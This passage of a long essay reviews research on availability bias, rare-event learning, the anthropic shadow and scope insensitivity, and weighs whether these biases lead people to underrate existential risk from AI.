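Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, a pattern the researchers called the primary bias. They also found a secondary bias, in which people gave much higher estimates for some causes than for others that killed about as many people. Estimates were high for dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and low for quiet ones such as diabetes and asthma.

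The students' estimate for homicide was "high" only in comparison with other causes of death. They put homicide at less than half its true figure, but the researchers counted it as overestimated because the estimate lay above the curve that best fitted all 41 causes.

The students' estimates also depended on the starting figure they were given. A second group of 31 students, who heard instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The car-accident group tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate those that killed more. In the electrocution group, the crossover was at around 250. So whether students overestimated a cause that killed 500 people a year depended partly on which starting figure they had heard.

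Newspaper coverage seemed to explain the secondary bias. The local paper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. In a 1979 follow-up study, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. Yudkowsky cites their finding that people's errors correlated with the papers' selective reporting at .85 and .89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These correlations are very strong, but they do not establish that the newspapers caused the errors, because editors and readers might find the same deaths striking.

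### Plotting the data the other way round

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the study in Berlin with German death statistics and 45 students. They found the primary bias again, then reversed it by plotting the same data differently. The cause is regression toward the mean, which Galton found in the heights of fathers and sons.

In an invented example, twelve diseases each kill 10, 1,000 or 100,000 people a year, and someone estimates the toll of each. Eight estimates are exactly right, and the other four are one step too high or too low.

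| True deaths | Estimated at 10 | Estimated at 1,000 | Estimated at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 diseases | 1 disease | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 disease | 2 diseases | 1 disease |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 disease | 3 diseases |

In the top row, the diseases that kill 10 people have estimates of 10, 10, 10 and 1,000. Averaged on a scale of powers of ten, that is about 32, so this person seems to overestimate rare diseases. The bottom row averages about 32,000, which looks like underestimation of common diseases. Grouping the same estimates by column reverses the pattern. The diseases that the person *estimated* at 10 really kill 10, 10, 10 and 1,000, or about 32 on average, so the person seems to underestimate rare diseases. Those estimated at 100,000 really kill about 32,000 on average, which looks like overestimation of common ones. Of the four errors in these estimates, two are too high and two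 are too low.

More generally, suppose that true and estimated values have the same average and the same spread, and that their correlation is *ρ*. Measure both from that average, as *x* for the true value and *y* for the estimate:

*average estimate, given true value x = ρx*

*average true value, given estimate y = ρy*

Unless the correlation is perfect, *ρ* is less than 1, and both results lie closer to the average than the value they start from.

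To repeat the analysis on the real data, take base-10 logarithms of the true tolls (*A*) and the students' estimates (*E*), leaving out causes with no deaths. Fit one curve that predicts *E* from *A*, and another that predicts *A* from *E*. Hertwig and colleagues obtained:

*log E = 1.5 + 0.057 log A + 0.099 (log A)²*

*log A = 1.27 + 0.47 log E + 0.045 (log E)²*

The first equation predicts that students will estimate about 45 deaths for a cause that kills 10 people and about 18,000 for one that kills 100,000. This is the famous bias, in which people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The second equation predicts actual deaths from the students' estimates. It predicts that a cause they put at 10 deaths kills about 61 people and one they put at 100,000 kills about 56,000, which is the opposite bias because the low estimate is too low and the high estimate is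 too high.

This reversal undermines the inference from the curve to a distorted memory, but the errors remain. To find out how students judge rare diseases, we have to sort the diseases by their true toll, and the estimates for the rare ones are then too high. Random error alone cannot explain this, because overestimates and underestimates of any one disease would cancel out. The estimates must also be pulled towards the middle. This can be sensible. Someone who has barely heard of tularemia, a rare infection that people catch from rabbits, would do well to guess near the average for infections, even though such guesses will be too high for the rarest diseases.

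An even simpler reason for some of the squeezing is that no estimate can go below zero. Seven of the 41 causes of death killed nobody in Germany in the years studied, so any error in estimating them had to be upwards. Among these, the students' median estimates were nine deaths a year for smallpox and 30 for floods.

### What regression leaves unexplained

If two causes kill about the same number of people, regression toward the mean should affect estimates of their death tolls about equally. In Germany, breast cancer, diabetes and all accidents each killed between 18,000 and 22,000 people a year. The students' median estimates were 4,000 for breast cancer, 400 for diabetes and 80,000 for accidents. Regression cannot explain a 200-fold difference between the estimates for diabetes and accidents. The secondary bias, or something like it, therefore remains after the reanalysis.

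To find out where these differences come from, Hertwig and colleagues measured what people could recall, which few earlier researchers had done. They asked one group to count the deaths from each cause among their family, friends and acquaintances. They also searched an archive of German newspapers for phrases such as "died from breast cancer", which appeared 3,302 times. Then they tested which of the two counts better predicted other people's judgements. They also compared both with a model in which people know the true frequencies but shift their estimates towards the average.

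Recall of personal acquaintances predicted people's answers better overall than newspaper mentions did. Over 736 pairs of risks, predictions based on personal recall missed the share of people choosing each answer by about 20 percentage points, about the same as the model with the true frequencies. Predictions based on newspapers missed by about 27 points. In 199 pairs, most people chose the wrong answer. Personal recall correctly predicted this for 162 of them, though it wrongly predicted a majority error in another 74 pairs. The model with the true frequencies could never predict a majority error.

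These results support one form of the availability heuristic and show why it often works. The number of deaths people recalled among their acquaintances correlated with the true toll at .87, compared with .43 for newspaper mentions. Deaths among acquaintances are a small sample, but they aren't selected for drama as newspaper stories are. Paying students for accuracy made no difference, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

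Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the role of the media more directly. He screened 816 articles that cited the 1978 study and found only two later datasets, one from the German study and one from Switzerland, that measured both people's estimates and media coverage for that study's list of causes. Following the descriptions in the original papers, he classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. He then compared each cause's true rank with its rank in media coverage and its rank in people's estimates.

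The media exaggerated dramatic causes of death, ranking them about 26 percentage points too high relative to undramatic ones. In people's estimates, the gap was only about 3 points, and the combined data were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to the estimates as if it did. The original American estimates showed the expected distortion, but the German and Swiss ones did not. Media coverage predicted estimates only in the American data, whereas deaths among acquaintances predicted them in all three datasets. The correlations Yudkowsky cites may therefore be right for the Americans studied in the 1970s but may not generalize well to other people.

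Pachur concludes that people consider where their examples come from and discount those from the media. He acknowledges that comparing the ranks of causes of death can miss large errors that leave the order unchanged. He also analysed estimates of how many people die, which can differ from how much a danger worries people.

### Why it can pay to think of disasters

Even when dramatic events come to mind too easily, this may be a good use of limited thinking time. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu (2018) argue this in *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, starting from the fact that a person making a decision can imagine only a few of the things that might happen.

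Consider a journey that goes well 99% of the time and otherwise leads to a loss of 1,000. The average loss is 10. Someone who imagines ten journeys, with disasters turning up at their true rate, has a 90% chance of imagining no disaster at all, and will then ignore the danger. Lieder and colleagues propose that an outcome should come to mind in proportion to

*p(o) × |u(o) − ū|*

where *p(o)* is the outcome's probability, *u(o)* is its value and *ū* is the average value. For the disaster this is 0.01 × 990 = 9.9, and for the safe journey it is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Disasters should therefore make up half of the imagined journeys, although they are only 1% of real ones.

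The person then has to correct for thinking of disasters so often. Each imagined outcome is weighted by its true probability divided by the rate at which it comes to mind, so a disaster gets a weight of 0.02 and a safe journey gets 1.98. If the person imagines five of each, the estimated loss is (5 × 0.02 × 1,000) / (5 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) = 10, which equals the true expected loss.

The correction works badly when a person imagines very little. Someone who imagines a single journey will picture a disaster half the time and expect to lose 1,000, and will otherwise expect to lose nothing. The average estimate across many such people is 500, which is 50 times too high. The theory therefore predicts that hurried people will exaggerate extreme events, and that this is worthwhile because it helps them avoid overlooking such events. This fits the ecological critics' view that a biased method can be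 a good one, but it doesn't support premise 4. Few outcomes are more extreme than human extinction, so if people's minds worked this way, and they thought of extinction as an extreme loss, it should occur to them too often.

### Which way availability points for AI

In a passage that Gigerenzer quotes, Slovic and his co-authors warned that "discussion of a low-probability hazard may increase its memorability" and so make it seem riskier. Others used the idea to argue that the public exaggerates the dangers of nuclear power. By that reasoning, every article that warns about AI would add to excessive fear. Premise 4, however, requires the availability heuristic to make existential risks seem smaller.

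Films make the problem harder for anyone who holds premise 4. Many people have watched an AI catastrophe in a film, and if people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them, we would expect the public to overestimate the danger. But that does not refute Yudkowsky's point about the lack of precedent, because someone can easily picture robots hunting survivors through ruins and still be unable to recall any real event like it.

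The outcome depends on what people do with examples they know are fictional. People might treat these examples as evidence and become too afraid, or set them aside and be unaffected. They might also overcorrect and dismiss a serious argument about AI because it reminds them of a film. In that case, films would lower concern *because* they come to mind so easily. Films could also make one kind of catastrophe seem more likely than another, so that people worry about armed robots and overlook an AI system that gains power without violence.

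The research on causes of death gives some reason to expect discounting. In the Swiss study, 85 people estimated deaths, and the measure of their media exposure included cases they remembered from films and novels as well as from the news. This measure did not predict their estimates once Pachur controlled for the true frequencies and for deaths among acquaintances. But those people had a better source, because they could recall relatives who had died of cancer or in car accidents. Nobody has such memories of an AI takeover. Even for real diseases, personal recall was often too sparse to help. When Hertwig and colleagues tested individuals on pairs of cancers and infections, recall favoured one answer in only 24% of cases, mostly because people knew nobody with either disease. They suggest that people then rely on other cues, such as how familiar a name sounds. For AI, people could well rely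 on news and films.

Evidence is mixed on whether media coverage affects how risky people think other hazards are. Pachur cites one study in which Americans' and Hungarians' risk judgments differed in line with what their media covered, and another that followed people over time and found that changes in coverage made no difference. He also accepts that television can shape people's impressions of how common some events are. None of this research measured beliefs about AI.

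People also have real experience of AI, most of it harmless. Someone who has asked a chatbot for hundreds of recipes and letters can remember many times when nothing terrible happened. Whether these memories count as examples depends on how the person understands the question. If the question is "How often does AI hurt people?", they will think of the chatbot. If it is "How often do new technologies cause disasters?", they might think of Chernobyl, and if it is "How often do predictions of doom come true?", they will think of many failed predictions. The availability heuristic does not determine which of these questions a person will ask.

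A direct test could copy the method of the German experiments. Researchers would ask one group to list every case they could think of in which AI did serious harm, along with where each came from, and then every case in which it did not. They would use these lists to predict how a second group would judge the chance of catastrophe. They could also show some people a film about hostile machines and others an unrelated film, then compare their estimates. Higher estimates after the film about hostile machines would be evidence against premise 4, at least for fiction. Lower estimates would support a mechanism that proponents have so far mostly assumed.

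## Rare events and disasters nobody has lived through

However good someone's memory is, it contains only what has already happened, and a rare disaster may not have happened yet. Suppose a severe flood has a probability *p* of hitting a town each year, that *p* never changes, and that a flood in one year makes a flood in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that a resident sees no such flood in *n* years is

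*(1 − p)ⁿ*

American flood maps mark the "100-year flood plain", the land that would be under water in a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. Someone who lives at its edge for 50 years has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing one. A family would have to stay for almost 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If residents judged the risk only by what they had seen in those 50 years, 60% of them would put it at zero. The other 40% would have seen about 1.3 floods each on average, and would put the risk at about 2.5% a year, which is much too high. Over many such towns, the estimates average exactly 1%. So experience can mislead most people in the same direction even when the average estimate is right, and a majority vote on whether to build a levee could go wrong as a result.

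Not even a minority of people have experienced human extinction. Anyone alive to check the record of the past 50 years would find no extinction, whether the yearly risk was 1% or 5%. A 50-year record without floods helps distinguish between these risks, because it would occur 60% of the time if the yearly risk of a flood were 1% and only 8% of the time if it were 5%. Writers on existential risk disagree about whether humanity's survival provides the same kind of evidence about extinction risk.

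### Choosing from experience and from description

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people treat rare events when they must learn the odds themselves. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of choices between gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, at no cost, to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

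| Choice | Rare event | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4, or 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance to win 32, or 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance to lose 4, or lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance to lose 32, or lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

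The last row is the closest to a disaster. Twice as many students risked the large loss when they had learned about it by pressing buttons as when they had read the odds. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, and students who pressed the buttons chose as if those events were less likely. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

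This is largely because the students stopped early. They typically pressed 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 18 of the 25 who could have won 32 never saw it come up. Small samples also tend to show a rare event less often than its odds imply. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and the event has a 10% chance on each draw, 392 of them will see it fewer than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often. These differences affected what students chose. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more, with the second half of a student's draws predicting 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%.

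*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found a much smaller average gap, of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. When both options were gambles, it almost disappeared on one measure and shrank on the other.

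They concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though they did not give a single figure for its share. In 36% of cases, people had stopped before seeing every possible outcome. But studies that reduced or removed this problem, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, still found an average gap of 14.8 points. That figure is hard to compare with the overall averages because the gap depends so much on the kind of choice and some of these methods changed the task in other ways. A cleaner test included only people whose draws happened to match the true odds closely, and the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Bad luck in sampling therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Another possible cause is that people give extra weight to recent draws, but the evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine found none and two found the opposite.

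### Floods and insurance

Robert Kates had described a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 1962, calling flood-plain residents "very much prisoners of their experience" in work that Yudkowsky cites.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) provides a larger test, using flood insurance records from across the United States over 18 years, during which 92% of counties had at least one major flood. The federal government sets the price of this insurance and does not raise it because a home has flooded, so a price change cannot explain why more people buy it after a flood. Take-up rose by as much as 9% in flooded communities and then fell steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

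This is odd, because most communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little to them. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years, a rate of 10% a year. If it floods again the next year, the rate rises to 6 in 51, or about 12%. But if a resident counts only the past few years, and the last five were dry, the new flood raises their estimate from zero to one in six. The estimate returns to zero once the flood is too old to be counted. Gallagher found that a model in which people use the whole 50-year record could not reproduce the rise and fall in insurance, but a model in which they discount old floods could.

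Take-up could fall back without individual homeowners forgetting, because new residents may know nothing about earlier floods. It did fall back faster in growing communities. The results also fit the availability heuristic, since a recent flood is easy to recall. Television may explain part of the increase in take-up after a flood. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, take-up rose about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase was no larger when the two communities had similar flood histories, although a flood in a similar place should be more informative.

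Yudkowsky cited people's refusal of heavily subsidised flood insurance as a sign of bias. But in the period Gallagher studied, most homeowners paid 30 to 40% more than the expected damage, and owners of older buildings paid roughly the expected damage. Someone could decline insurance at those prices without misjudging the risk, although many people reasonably pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss. The rise and fall in purchases is better evidence of a problem than their low level, because neither the price nor the underlying risk changed much.

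If the laboratory result held for flood maps, which describe a risk, the maps should lead people to give floods too much weight. Yet, as Gallagher (2014) points out, homeowners seemed to discount old floods even though detailed maps summarised the risk for them. *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions* (Cai and Song, 2015) found that playing an insurance game that simulated disasters raised farmers' purchases of real weather insurance by 46%, apparently without changing how likely they thought a disaster was. But when farmers also learned the probability of a disaster, that information had more effect than the game, the reverse of the pattern among homeowners. This may be because a simulated disaster affects people less than a real flood does, and a probability that a researcher has just explained influences them more than a public map.

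How long the effect of a disaster lasts also varies. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied a storm that flooded land both inside and outside the official 100-year flood zone. The increase in insurance had vanished after three years inside the zone but was highly persistent just outside it. One possible explanation is that people outside the zone had taken the map to mean they were safe and learned otherwise from the storm, while people inside had already been warned.

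### When a small sample is good enough

Defenders of ecological rationality can accept nearly all of this and still deny that relying on a few experiences is foolish, because looking for more information takes time and may bring little benefit. In the first choice in the table, the gamble pays 3.2 on average and the certain option pays 3. Someone who tries the gamble seven times and then picks whichever option has paid better will choose the gamble only if it paid out at least six times. The chance of this is about 58%, barely better than a coin toss. But the wrong choice lowers the average payoff by only 0.2, so this person earns about 3.12 on average, less than 3% below what someone who knew the odds would earn.

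Small samples can even make choosing easier. Wulff and colleagues report an argument by Hertwig and Pleskac that a few draws tend to exaggerate the difference between two options. In the pooled data, the payoffs people experienced typically differed by about 40% between the options, compared with 19% in the written versions. People also sample more when more is at stake. They made more draws when they could lose money, and in one study a tenfold increase in payments raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33.

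This is a good defence of the habit in the conditions where researchers tested it. The worst outcome in the 2004 experiment was a loss of 32 points, worth 64 cents, and students could see it come up while practising without losing anything. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to take a risk to learn about it, but they can still recover from most mistakes. Someone who builds too close to a river may lose a house and then move uphill, and the neighbours can learn from the loss.

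None of that helps when people cannot recover from the first mistake. Suppose humanity adopts a technology with a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and plans to stop if something goes badly wrong. The formula *(1 − p)ⁿ* now gives the chance that anyone is left, which is 60% after 50 years and 37% after 100. Waiting for a larger sample makes extinction more likely, because collecting more data means using the technology for longer. People also never get the chance to see the event and then give it its proper weight.

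The ecological defence therefore no longer holds here by its own standard, as Gigerenzer's turkey illustrates. A defender could reply that sensible people would switch to another method when they lack relevant experience, and sometimes they can. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the chance of a black hole hitting the Earth from what they know about nearby stars, without having observed a collision. For AI, the corresponding method would be to reason about how such systems work and what they might do. The absence of a disaster so far is not enough to justify rejecting that reasoning. Experience could still be a guide if the danger came with smaller accidents that people could survive and learn from.

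### The anthropic shadow

Some writers go further and argue that the historical record makes extinction look less likely than it is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses *P* for the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period and *Q* for the probability that humanity would survive it. Its example is a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1.

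Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. They also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. On the 550 planets where anyone is left to look, only 50 records contain an eruption, or about 9%, although the true chance was 50%. In general:

*share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)*

Dividing *P* by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter, which is 5.5 here. The parameter grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

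Ćirković and colleagues use this to criticise a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Hut and Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with more energy than any collider for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. They prefer an estimate by Tegmark and Bostrom based on when planets form. If events that destroy planets were common, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. The estimate puts the rate of one such disaster, a collapse of the vacuum, below one in a billion per year.

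*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that survivors have unrepresentative records but should not correct for this. Its example is a catastrophe that kills nobody but can permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

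Suppose people think it equally likely that the chance of such a catastrophe was 50% or 10%, and they know it would have turned the sky green. The probability of a blue sky was then 50% if the risk was high and 90% if it was low. If they see a blue sky, they should lower the probability that the risk was high from 50% to 50/(50 + 90), or about 36%. This inference is sound even though everyone who sees a blue sky has a record free of catastrophes, just as everyone who survives has a record free of extinctions. If survivors may reason in the same way, there is no anthropic shadow.

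Defenders of the shadow can reply that people can observe a green sky but cannot observe their own extinction, so they should never treat being alive as evidence. The essay tests this with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and survives the first round. If survival is not evidence about which gun was picked, the player has no reason to prefer either gun for the second round. But a player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has about a one in 1,000 chance, so it is hard to believe that the survivor has learned nothing about the gun.

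The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if very many inhabited planets all face the same unknown danger. Some will survive whether the danger is high or low, so the existence of survivors is unsurprising. People who compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planets' histories then learn nothing about the danger from being alive, which restores the shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that this choice of comparison is arbitrary and that a different one removes the effect. It also notes that Bostrom, in an earlier book, rejected arguments whose conclusions depend too heavily on such choices. The roulette case seems to rule out the stronger claim that survival can never be evidence, but the claim about many planets is harder to settle.

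The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. Humanity has lived with highly capable AI for only a few years, and surviving so short a period is weak evidence of safety with or without an anthropic shadow. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history generally reveals little about hazards that humans create, and their critic considers only dangers whose rate has stayed roughly constant. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The chance of surviving five years is 95% at the lower risk and 77% at the higher. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it lowers the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to 45%, and the danger may grow as the systems become more capable.

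### Learning about AI risk from descriptions

Nobody has experienced extinction by AI, so most people who know of the risk have read or heard about it. In laboratory studies, people who read that something terrible has a small chance of happening tend to choose as if the chance were larger. This suggests that people would give the risk of extinction too much weight rather than too little.

People usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to consider them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks. If this holds for AI, the same person might ignore the danger all year and then exaggerate it on a questionnaire. Premise 4, that these habits lower concern, could therefore be true of daily life but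 not of survey answers.

Experience with AI may still affect how people respond to warnings. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents read on a website that about one child in 14,000 has seizures as a side effect of a vaccine. Their doctor knows the same statistic but may worry less, having vaccinated many children and hardly ever seen it happen. People who use AI every day without harm could be like the doctor, and people who have only read about it could be like the parents. But the doctor's experience is evidence about the danger itself, because some vaccinated children do have seizures that a doctor could see. Years of harmless conversations with a chatbot are much weaker evidence about what a far more powerful system would do.

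The findings about description also concern choices more than beliefs. Someone can know that a loss has a 10% chance and still avoid it as if the chance were 20%. The students in these experiments had no reason to doubt the odds on the screen, but people can disbelieve an estimate of AI risk. If they think the true figure is close to zero, they may give that tiny chance too much weight and still worry less than someone who believed the estimate.

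## Scope insensitivity and large death tolls

A person can have a fair idea of how likely a catastrophe is and still respond too weakly if the number of deaths makes little difference to them. Much of the evidence for this scope insensitivity comes from surveys that ask people how much they would pay.

### Birds, lakes and drinking water

Clean lakes and wild birds have no market price, so economists often value them by asking people what they would pay for a programme to protect them, a method called contingent valuation. Yudkowsky relied on an experiment from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), in which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to cover open oil ponds where migrating birds drown. Each shopper read one of three figures for the number of birds this would save.

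| Birds saved | People asked | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

Few people could afford to offer the same amount per bird regardless of the number of birds, since $80 for 2,000 birds would imply $8,000 for 200,000. But Desvousges and colleagues tested only whether offers rose at all, and found no significant increase. Individual answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, so a survey of this size could easily have failed to detect a $20 increase in the average offer.

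Exxon paid for the study after its tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. The company expected to face a claim for damages based on contingent valuation, so it stood to gain from evidence that the method was unreliable. One of the researchers later wrote that Exxon had not influenced what the team studied or how.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey by Carson and Mitchell about chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Unlike the bird study, this survey concerned human lives, and the larger number did make a difference.

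### What counts as insensitive

Richard Carson, an economist and co-author of the water survey, became a leading defender of contingent valuation. His *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) lists more than 30 studies, several of them his own, in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and offered to pay significantly more for the larger amount. He attributes most failures to find this difference to small samples, confusing descriptions and hurried surveys in shopping malls or by telephone.

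The bird questionnaire, for example, also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small, fairly similar figures. In another well-known result, Kahneman reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50%, which nobody had tested statistically.

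People can also have good reasons to offer less money for a larger change. In a survey about horse farms in Kentucky, people valued a plan to preserve all of the farms less than a plan to preserve 75% of them, probably because they doubted that the full plan would work. Similarly, someone might offer little for a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe because they doubt it would succeed, even if they care a great deal about the number of lives at stake. At Mono Lake in California, people valued two successive rises in the water level highly but a third much less, because it would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers.

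Carson and Yudkowsky define insensitivity differently. For Carson, people are insensitive if they offer no more for a larger amount, and economic theory predicts that they should offer more but not how much more. Yudkowsky also counts people as insensitive if their offers rise by a far smaller proportion than the number of lives. The water survey therefore supports both of them. Yudkowsky cites it as an example of scope neglect, while Carson's list of studies that found sensitivity includes a drinking-water study by the same two researchers, probably based on the same data.

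The bird questionnaire itself gave a similar result when two other researchers, Schkade and Payne, used it with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. After Carson removed the two largest answers, the average offers for the three numbers of birds were $54, $62 and $88. The average offer therefore rose by 64% while the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Carson concludes from this that people respond to scope, but the response is far from proportional.

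Economists still disagree about how large the response to scope should be. In 1993 an expert panel convened by a US government agency said that surveys with "inadequate responsiveness" to scope were unreliable. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) recount in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that critics of the method later proposed criteria for adequacy, but that nearly all earlier studies lacked the data to apply them. Whitehead (2024) was still disputing a related test with some of the same critics.

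Carson's evidence rules out the claim that people always ignore numbers, but it is consistent with the weaker claim in premise 2, that people respond much less to a larger problem than its size would suggest. Later research on charity supports premise 2. In 2023, Maier, Caviola, Schubert and Harris reported that they had tried and failed to make people's giving proportional to the number who needed help.

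### Saving the same number of lives

Payments are an awkward measure because people have limited budgets. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked about benefits instead. They told 162 students that a plane carrying water-purification equipment could keep about 1,500 sick Rwandan refugees alive each day. The students rated the benefit from 0 to 8 and decided whether to send the plane.

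When the plane was going to a camp of 11,000 people, the average rating was 6.5 and students chose to send it 93% of the time. For a camp of 250,000, the average rating was 4.5 and they sent it 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more people in the small camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with how our senses register an extra candle easily in a dark room but hardly at all in a bright one.

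In another study, they asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number however many people the disease killed, and their median answer was only 100.

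The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. The first would save 10,000 of 15,000 victims, the second 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. Only 16% ranked them by the share of victims saved, while the largest group ranked them by the number saved. So numbing weakened greatly when people could compare the options.

Unlike the bird survey, these studies kept the number of lives saved the same and changed the number of people in danger. Students seemed to judge the benefit partly as a proportion. Yudkowsky describes a similar experiment in which a measure to save 98% of 150 lives won more support than one to save all 150. If people think in proportions, preventing extinction should be more appealing, because it would save 100% of humanity. But most projects offer something closer to lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would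 gain much less from this way of thinking.

Psychologists often describe numbing with a power law:

*felt size = k × (number of deaths)^β*

If *β* is 1, twice as many deaths feel twice as bad. A study of how people perceive deaths in wars estimated *β* at 0.32, so ten times as many deaths feel only about twice as bad. The drinking-water payments correspond to a *β* of about 0.22. But when the war study presented the same casualties as deaths per day, *β* rose to 0.99, so people responded almost in proportion. People evidently can respond to such differences, at least when the presentation is helpful.

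Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) analysed about 19 million posts from 12 countries between March and June 2020. As deaths mounted, people wrote more about death but used fewer emotional words. Dyer and Kolic interpret this as numbing, but the largest death tolls also came later, so people may simply have got used to the news. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, an analysis published in *Psychological Science*, found that donations after natural disasters depend on the number of people killed but not on the number of survivors affected, although the survivors receive the aid. These donors respond to a number that is a poor measure of how much help is needed.

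### One image, or a feeling of having helped

Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people who read about the oil ponds picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feeling about this bird determines how much they offer to pay. In the researchers' view, that feeling is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying. Larger numbers sometimes raise offers a little, and the researchers proposed that this happens because people add a small amount for the number of victims instead of multiplying by it.

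In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested the link between feelings and numbers by giving Swedish students 70 kronor and asking them to donate some of it. Some students saw a photograph and description of one hungry child, and others saw two children. On average they gave 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two, and they felt better about giving to one. The difference in donations was small and would not have been statistically significant in the usual two-sided test, although the difference was larger when the donations were hypothetical.

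Donations fell, but they should have stayed the same if a single image were the whole explanation. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to each child in a group and so feel less for them. In a further experiment, describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline. For existential risk, this implies that concern depends on whether people have any image to respond to. Picturing one dying family might disturb people more than thinking about eight billion people, and those who picture nothing might hardly be disturbed at all.

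Another explanation, from Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch, is that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. A $25 donation might provide this however many birds it saved. Carson replies that an economist need not care why people pay, provided they really would. He also points out that offers in different surveys range from 65 cents for a scheme to manage a fish stock to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment, so people are not buying a standard amount of satisfaction. The moral satisfaction theory also does not easily explain the refugee study, in which students rated benefits and gave no money. But it may explain why a person who has just donated to one cause feels no need to donate to a much larger one.

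### Ranking a disaster against remembered ones

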